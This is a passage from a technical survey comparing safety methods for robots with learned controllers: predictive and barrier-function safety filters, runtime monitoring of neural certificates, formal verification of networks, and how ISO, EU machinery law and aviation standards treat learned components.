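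Measurements of moving obstacles also go out of date. The lidars on the Franka arm deliver at most 20 scans a second, and a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 10 cm between scans. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the lag grows with the obstacle's speed, and that avoiding a fast obstacle may require more speed than the arm has. Delay matters less for a slow hazard. In simulations by Agarwal and Raghunathan, where the hazard moved at 5 cm/s, the collision rate was about the same for every update interval up to one second. With updates every four seconds, the filter did no better than with a single position measurement at the start.

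A filter can at least react between the policy's decisions. On the Franka arm, the policy produced a new series of movements ten times a second, while the filter checked commands 150 times a second.

### Contact

Most filters forbid contact, but a robot that picks up objects has to touch them. Gao and colleagues note that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

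Wilkinson and colleagues treat an object as part of the arm once the gripper holds it. In simulation, leaving out this step reduced the share of collision-free episodes from 91.2% to 76.7%. Their proof assumes the object doesn't move in the gripper. To allow for slipping, they enlarge the protected volume by the greatest distance they expect the object to shift, though in simulation some objects slipped much further.

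Contact can also invalidate the rest of the proof. The filter chooses joint velocities and relies on a lower-level controller to produce them. An arm that presses against a table doesn't move as commanded, and the resulting error can make it collide with something else.

Contact is harder to handle in proofs about networks than in filters. Each possible contact, such as a foot that may or may not catch on a cable, can double the number of cases to check, so ten can produce 1,024 cases. None of the neural controllers proved safe in the earlier examples had to grasp or push anything. A filter can use a physics simulator to predict contact, as Shield-Loco does, but this provides no guarantee.

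### When the safety software stops

A proof about a filter applies only when the filter runs. Agarwal and Raghunathan's implementation executes the policy's original command whenever the optimisation problem has no solution, so the robot loses protection in what may be the most dangerous situations. Braking would usually be a better default for an arm, but a drone needs a different one because it can't switch off its motors in flight.

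Shared hardware is another weakness. Agarwal and Raghunathan run the policy, the tracker and the filter on one laptop. The policy and filter use different processors in the laptop, but a power failure or an operating system crash would stop all three. The usual precaution is a small, separate controller that stops the robot safely if no approved command arrives in time. The controller needs its own power supply, and its own sensors if stopping requires any.

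A filter adds software that can fail, but engineers can run it on a separate computer, where it can take over if the policy crashes. A verified network has no such backup unless engineers add one.

### Checking a certificate along the robot's path

Runtime monitoring can catch some failures of a neural certificate that nobody has managed to verify in full. The robot will visit only a tiny part of its state space, so a monitor checks the certificate's conditions just ahead of its current position. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a monitor for barrier functions made of ReLUs:

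1. From the current state and the limits on commands, it encloses every state that the robot could reach within a chosen time. It doesn't need access to the controller.
2. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, the robot continues.
3. Otherwise, the monitor follows the edge of the certificate's safe set through the enclosure and checks the barrier conditions there, one linear region at a time.
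4. If a condition fails, it raises an alarm or triggers a backup controller.

To raise the alarm in time, the monitor must look ahead by the time the robot needs to reach safety plus two checking intervals. The cart takes 1 s to stop from 2 m/s, so with a check every 0.1 s the monitor must look 1.2 s ahead.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite with six state variables. For one certificate, full verification hadn't finished after two hours. The monitor found a fault in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 s, and in 164 of the 323 with a lookahead of 20 s. These alarms mean that a condition fails somewhere the satellite could go, not that the satellite was about to leave the safe region. Looking further ahead gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms. Checks took less than 16 ms on average, well within the control interval of 100 ms, but the guarantee requires every check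 to finish on time.

After an alarm, the robot can slow down, stop or switch to a trusted controller, provided that one of these is still safe. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that near the edge of the safe set, the fail-safe may come too late. For example, an alarm is too late if the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s. Part of the safety argument therefore moves from the network to the backup, and engineers have to make sure that a safe backup is always available. A predictive filter checks this condition at every step.

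The monitor also relies on a model of the robot. Engineers can test that model during operation by comparing each predicted barrier value with the value measured one step later. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026), which concerns a drone working with a ground vehicle, shows that bounding this prediction error limits how much the guarantee weakens, as it does for CBF filters under model error. If a measured value falls short of its prediction by more than the bound, the assumption behind the guarantee has failed, and the robot can slow down as a precaution.

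This comparison can't reveal a constant sensor error. The 15 cm offset on the Go2 shifts the predicted and measured positions equally, so they still match. Detecting the offset requires an independent measurement, such as the motion-capture recording Rober and colleagues made of the robot's true path.

### The dispute over proofs about physical systems

Some advocates of formal verification hope to prove that drones and other machines can't cause harm. Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of a wet floor, a gust of wind or a person. For example, engineers formally checked the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check covered the design's logic, but not the landing or the possibility of a defective transistor.

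The verified racing car's crashes support the objection. They happened in a hallway with reflective surfaces, but the proofs had assumed that lidar rays never reflect off a wall.

A proof gives engineers specific assumptions to test, whereas the claim "the arm is safe" is too vague to check. Agarwal and Raghunathan state that the barrier conditions keep the arm safe if the hazard stays still, the state and shapes are known exactly, the arm starts in a safe state, and the filter acts continuously and always finds a solution. They then explain which of these conditions the physical system breaks, and present the reduction in collisions as a measurement rather than a guarantee.

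This argument supports using proofs, but it doesn't show that they make a physical robot certain to be safe. A list of assumptions includes only those that somebody thought to write down. Tests of those assumptions usually give statistical evidence, so the conclusion about the robot is statistical too. If five assumptions each hold in 99% of runs, at least one may fail in up to 5% of runs, and the proof doesn't cover those runs.

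A proof is still useful, because engineers can test the assumptions behind a proven filter separately. For example, they can measure the cart's braking on a wet floor in an afternoon, and the result remains valid whichever network drives the cart. Without a proof, they have to test the robot's behaviour as a whole, and much of that evidence may no longer apply once they retrain the policy.

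## Performance, upkeep and certification compared

Engineers choosing a safety method must also consider how fast the robot can work under it, how much they must redo after each change, and whether a regulator will accept it. The first table shows what each method guarantees. Its last column gives the number of state variables in the larger published examples, some of which had gaps in their proofs.

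| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | Constraints hold at every step, whatever the policy outputs | Bounded model error, valid terminal set, known state, solver on time | 6 on a real car, 12 in simulation |
| One-step CBF filter | The same | A barrier the robot can always satisfy within its command limits | No fixed limit, since the barrier often covers a simplified model |
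| Network with a Lyapunov or barrier certificate | The robot stays in a region and, with a Lyapunov function, reaches its target | Exact model or bounded error | 8 |
| Network with a reachability proof | No forbidden state within a set time | The same, and a start inside the chosen set | 12 |
| Network copied from MPC, with a statistical test | The copy stays close to a proven controller in, say, 99% of runs | A robust MPC, and test runs that resemble real use | 2 |
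| Copied network with a check on each plan | Constraints hold at every step | Exact model, valid terminal set, safe first plan | 10 |
| Network tested by sampling | At most 1% of runs fail, with 99% confidence | A realistic simulator and realistic starting states | 12 |
| Learned safety filter | Usually none, only measured failure rates | Test runs that resemble real use | Dozens (a humanoid with 29 joints) |

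The second table covers computing and hardware.

| Method | Computing before operation | Computing during operation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | Terminal set and error bound | One optimisation per step, typically milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | Miniature racing car, wheel loader |
| One-step CBF filter | Search for a valid barrier | A small QP | Arms, four-legged robots, a truck, a racing drone |
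| Network with a certificate | Up to 58 hours | One network evaluation | None |
| Network with a reachability proof | Seconds to 115 hours | One network evaluation | Small racing car |
| Copied network, statistical test | Up to millions of solved problems | About 0.2 to 3 ms | Impact wrench and robot arm, neither with a safety guarantee |
| Copied network, plan check | 2 hours of training to 4,100 processor hours | About 0.2 to 0.4 ms | None |
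| Network tested by sampling | 14 to 32 hours on up to 1,000 cores for a quadrotor | One network evaluation | Cart and pole, quadrotor |
| Learned safety filter | Training in a simulator | A few network evaluations | Four-legged robots, a humanoid |

None of these examples combines a complete deterministic proof with a complicated physical robot. The humanoid's learned filter had no formal guarantee. A search found no counterexamples for the racing car's terminal set, but that isn't a proof. CBF filters have run on the widest range of machines, but often nobody has checked that the motors can always deliver what the barrier requires.

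### What a filter costs

A filter that never intervenes only adds computing time. Near the limits, the safety margin also reduces the robot's performance. For example, a cart starts at rest 10 m from a wall and has to stop beside it as soon as possible. With a perfect model, it accelerates at 2 m/s² for half the distance, brakes at the same rate for the other half and arrives after 4.47 s. If the filter reserves 0.3 m/s² of braking for corrections and stops the cart 5 cm short, the trip takes 4.65 s, or 4% longer.

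A network proved safe in the smaller set $v^2/3 \leq d$ can be relied on to brake at only 1.5 m/s², so its trip takes 4.83 s, or 8% longer. That margin covers only the network's own imprecision, and a real cart would need a larger one to cover model error as well. A more precise network could use a larger set and lose less time.

Interventions can reduce performance far more than margins do if the policy isn't prepared for them. In simulation, the filter kept Huriot and colleagues' car from reaching most of its goals. The miniature racing car's network, by contrast, trained with its filter in place and soon needed few corrections. A team can therefore avoid part of the loss, but only if it can train the policy and the filter together.

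### What learned control gains

Racing is a good test of what a learned controller can add, because any unused thrust makes the lap slower. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three controllers by flying a drone through a sequence of gates. The first used MPC to follow a path that an optimiser had spent hours computing in advance. The second, contouring control, was an MPC that planned during flight and balanced progress along a reference path against deviation from it. The third was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to make progress through the gates.

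All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model with varied thrust and drag, in a more detailed simulator, and on the physical drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights:

| Test | Path computed in advance | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
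| Detailed simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The optimisers were faster as long as the model was nearly right and the drone stayed in the air. On the physical drone, the controller with the precomputed path crashed right after launch. Its path used full thrust throughout, which left no spare thrust for corrections.

Engineers can make these optimisers reliable by slowing them down. In earlier work, the first controller, with a lower thrust limit, completed every flight at 6.12 s per lap, and a carefully tuned contouring controller averaged 5.8 s. The network was 8% to 13% faster than these versions. But it failed in 15% of its flights, so the comparison doesn't show that it would be faster at equal reliability.

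Song and colleagues also looked for the cause of the network's advantage. A network trained to follow the precomputed path tracked it less closely than MPC did, so reinforcement learning wasn't the better optimiser. They then trained two networks with the same algorithm, one to follow the path and one to make progress through the gates. Only the network trained to make progress passed every gate in the detailed simulator. It flew closer to the middle of the gates, which left more room for error. They conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it could optimise a better objective.

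This result is a weaker argument against safety filters than it may seem, because a filter leaves the objective to the policy. A network can still pursue progress through the gates while an optimiser checks only for collisions. However, a filter must keep some thrust in reserve, and a drone at full thrust has none. The filter would therefore reduce performance most in the conditions where learned control gains the most. Both effects are small for a warehouse cart that rarely drives at its limits.

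The comparison also left out robust MPC. Both optimisers planned with one fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning can train a network on many variations of it. The experiment with two objectives partly answers this objection, because neither of its networks trained on varied models.

Later results support this. According to *Race to Recovery* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, reinforcement learning has surpassed MPC in racing and drifting and has beaten expert humans. Examples include superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo and a drone called Swift that outflew champion pilots using only its onboard sensors. These results measure speed, and a controller can win races without any guarantee that it will avoid collisions.

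Engineers can also combine the two kinds of control. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) places an MPC inside a learned policy. A network sets the MPC's cost function, and the MPC computes the commands. Training passes derivatives back through the optimiser, so the network learns which costs lead to fast laps. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond the MPC's short horizon. The combination matched ordinary reinforcement learning at speeds up to 21 m/s and kept the MPC's ability to predict, which helped in unfamiliar situations.

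Such a hybrid could also allow a safety proof. The shifted-plan argument doesn't depend on the objective, so it still holds with a learned cost function as long as the model, the constraints and the terminal set stay fixed.

Shield-Loco and the MPC filter for humanoids similarly use an optimiser to guide a learned walking policy. Both are research systems, so they are weak evidence of what manufacturers install in commercial robots.

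### What engineers must redo after a change

Gao and colleagues note that new network weights need validation before release. That is true of every method here, since even a well-guarded robot has to do its job. The methods differ in how much of the safety argument engineers have to rebuild:

| Method | Retrained policy | Heavier payload | New obstacle layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | Nothing, unless the filter's model includes the policy | Model, error bound and terminal set | Usually nothing, if obstacles are inputs and the terminal set remains valid |
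| One-step CBF filter | Nothing | Barrier, and the check against motor limits | Barrier terms for the new obstacles |
| Network with a certificate or reachability proof | The whole proof | The whole proof, perhaps after retraining | The whole proof, if it includes obstacles |
| Copied network, statistical test | The test | MPC, training examples, network and test | The same, unless obstacles are inputs |
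| Copied network, plan check | Nothing | Model and terminal set | As for a predictive filter |
| Network tested by sampling | All test runs | Simulator settings and all test runs | All test runs |
| Learned safety filter | Nothing, or retraining if it learned the value of one particular policy | Retraining and new tests | New tests |

A filter's independence from the policy is only a partial advantage, because the filter still depends on the robot's payload. Suppose the cart weighs 100 kg and its motor can brake with at most 200 N, which gives the 2 m/s² used earlier. With a 50 kg load, the same force gives only 1.33 m/s², and stopping from 2 m/s takes 1.5 m instead of 1 m, so the old filter would let the loaded cart hit the wall.

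To repair the filter for the loaded cart, the engineer only has to replace $v^2/4 \leq d$ with $v^2/2.67 \leq d$. A network trained on the empty cart may brake too late for the loaded one, and its engineers would then have to retrain it before they could attempt a new proof. Repairing the filter is harder for a seven-joint arm, because the load changes the forces on every joint and the terminal set has to account for all of them.

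Designers can avoid the repair by planning for the heaviest load from the start. The empty cart must then slow to 1.63 m/s at a distance of 1 m, although 2 m/s would be safe. A proof about a network can also cover a range of loads if mass is added as an input, but the verifier has a larger box of inputs to search.

Proof time matters more when the policy changes often. Li and colleagues' proof for a planar quadrotor took 58 hours. If a team retrained a similar policy every week, the proof would run for about a third of each week, and the team couldn't release the new policy if the proof failed. With a safety filter, the team could release the new policy as soon as it performed well enough.

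Retraining the policy does not invalidate the filter's proof, but it may invalidate the bound on model error that the proof assumes. If engineers estimated that bound from flights under a cautious policy, a faster policy may take the robot into conditions where the model is less accurate and the error exceeds the bound. A sensible update procedure would therefore compare predicted and actual movements again after every release.

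Some changes, such as brake wear, happen without a software release. If the filter relies on a braking limit, a technician can check that limit with a test stop at the start of each shift.

### How standards treat learned components

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes between the same two arrangements. It covers AI inside a safety function, which is a part of the control system meant to prevent harm, such as an automatic stop. It also covers non-AI safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI. The network is part of the safety argument only in the first case. The document also covers using AI to design safety functions, for example when a network helps to find a barrier.

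This document is a technical report and offers only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. The first part of the successor keeps the same division, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when ISO's comment period closed in April 2026.

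Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition was the standard's first major revision since 2011. The protective measures in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* include software limits on motion, limits on power and force, and speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot when a person comes too close.

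Speed and separation monitoring works much like the cart's filter, except that the obstacle also moves. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 1 s and 1 m to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time, so the cart has to start braking when they are 2.6 m apart. This calculation is the same whether a fixed program or a neural network chose the cart's speed.

The standard treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so it leaves the hazards of a particular installation, such as welding, to its second part. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* adds that the first part doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, although their makers can use its principles. A household humanoid would therefore need a different standard.

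### European machinery law

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will apply from 20 January 2027. The version first published gave 14 January, a miscalculation that the EU soon corrected, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of product, two of which concern machine learning, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. One covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The other covers machines with such systems built in, though the assessment applies only to those systems.

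On a plain reading, these categories could include both a learned safety filter and a network that has to keep the robot safe by itself. They would not include a conventional filter around a learned policy, because the component that ensures safety doesn't learn. The conventional filter would still be a safety component, since the regulation's indicative list includes "software ensuring safety functions". A predictive filter with a learned dynamics model is harder to classify.

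Whether a safety network needs mandatory independent assessment depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define. Most networks in robots are frozen, meaning they stop learning before they leave the factory. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) reads the term broadly, to include behaviour that a machine learned during training. A narrower reading would cover only machines that keep changing in use and so exempt frozen networks, but a manufacturer who relies on it is taking a legal risk.

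The regulation also contains technical requirements, several of which resemble constraints in a safety filter:

- A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine learns.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.
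- The manufacturer must enable a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, kept for five years, and for self-evolving machines a record of safety-related decisions, kept for one year.

Some filters, like the one on Agarwal and Raghunathan's arm, pass on the policy's raw command whenever their optimisation fails, which seems hard to reconcile with the rule on protective devices. The movement-space rule suits a filter because engineers can write the permitted space directly into the constraints. The version log makes frequent updates to learned safety components easier for inspectors to see.

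Machinery had been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the EU changed this, and most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery directly (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for such systems, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. Member states may also permit tests of such systems in real-world conditions if they first set up a framework of safeguards.

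The machinery rules may apply for up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements take effect. A company designing a robot today has to guess some of what an assessor will require in 2028.

The amendment also redefined "safety component" in a way that may favour filters. In the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system used only to optimise performance doesn't count as a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A manufacturer could argue that the policy's failure endangers nobody, but only if a reliable filter stands between the policy and the motors. An authority might still assess the policy on its own, and the wording doesn't settle which approach is right.

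### Aviation practice

Aviation has a standard for the arrangement with a filter. Aircraft software usually goes through design-time assurance, in which engineers assess each component's possible failures before flight and trace the code back to written requirements. A trained network is hard to fit into this process because its behaviour comes from millions of fitted numbers, none of which implements a requirement on its own.

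The standards body ASTM (2021) therefore offers run-time assurance as an alternative for complex functions, including machine learning. In ASTM's description, a safety monitor watches the aircraft and, if the complex function is driving it towards an unsafe state, disengages that function and starts a recovery function. This is the Simplex idea, which hands over control completely instead of making small corrections as a predictive filter does.

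The standard, F3269, covers drones. The appendices to ASTM's 2021 edition work through examples of a ground-collision system, a machine-learning autopilot and an adaptive function based on a neural network. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, so following the standard doesn't by itself earn approval. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, discuss the reasoning behind a further revision.

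The certification route for learned components that must themselves be trustworthy is less advanced. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on guidance for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) expected to publish the guidance in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026.

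### The case for a simple gate, and the best reply

Hobbs and colleagues favor run-time assurance because, they argue, the safety proof gets no harder as the driving component grows more complex. The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* applies the same idea to cars, with an untrusted network driving and simple, provable code restricting what it can output. Its argument starts with an operating system core that has proven run times and no memory errors, then adds sensors with known failure rates, and then a set of driving rules.

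The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal account of what a car must do to avoid causing a crash. For a car that follows another, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\,\tau)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\tau$ is the rear car's reaction time, during which it may still accelerate at up to $a$. It then brakes at $b$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $B$. If both drive at 20 m/s, with $\tau = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ m/s², the gap must be at least 40.4 m.

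A few lines of code can check this rule, and a person can review them in an afternoon, but no comparable review is possible for the driving network. According to the essay, such a gate doesn't make the network a good driver, and the proof assumes correct sensors and other road users who follow the rules. If the front car hits a lorry and stops dead, it decelerates faster than $B$ allows, and the safe gap would have been 65.4 m.

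The strongest objection to the gate is that it still depends on neural networks, which usually locate other cars and pedestrians. Redundancy reduces this risk if failures are independent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if two components fail independently, each at most once in $n$ cases, they fail together at most once in $n^2$. For example, if a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, both would miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million.

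But if all these misses occur in heavy rain, which accounts for 1% of encounters, each sensor misses one pedestrian in ten in those conditions. Even if their failures are otherwise unrelated, both miss the same one in a hundred pedestrians in heavy rain, or one in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times the rate given by the simple calculation.

This reply weakens the claim that a gate makes a car provably safe, but it isn't a reason to prefer a verified driving network, which would rely on the same cameras.

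### The case for verifying the network, and the best reply

Li and colleagues argue that engineers should formally verify the controllers of safety-critical robots, because good performance in tests is not enough. They attribute the poor record of older methods largely to tools that made little use of graphics cards or worked only for particular kinds of network. Their own verifier accepts almost any calculation built from standard operations. An engineer can usually switch from a stability proof to a barrier proof by changing only a few lines of code.

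Verification can also show, through a Lyapunov proof, that the robot reaches its goal. A filter can't guarantee this, because a robot that never moves still satisfies the filter's constraints. And a verified network needs no safe fallback at run time, which matters for machines that can't simply stop.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more broadly for guarantees over testing. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Test results also go out of date. A car that has driven a million miles safely may do worse once other drivers learn that it always gives way and take advantage of this.

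Their definition applies the guarantee to the AI together with its other software and hardware, so a network behind a gate can qualify, and their argument doesn't favour verifying the network in particular. The comparison with bridges also has a weakness, because a robot's policy may change every month, while a bridge stays much the same after it opens.

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues concerns whether verification is practical. The earlier edition of ASTM's drone standard described complex functions as too challenging to verify with conventional software methods. Graphics cards have since made verification feasible in simulation for small controllers with up to about a dozen state variables, but not for policies that work from camera images.

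Verifiers may become useful inside the optimiser as well. Li and colleagues show that α,β-CROWN can solve MPC problems with a learned model and prove a limit on how much better any other plan could be. When an ordinary solver finds no safe plan, a verifier could prove that none exists, if it finished before the robot needed its next command.
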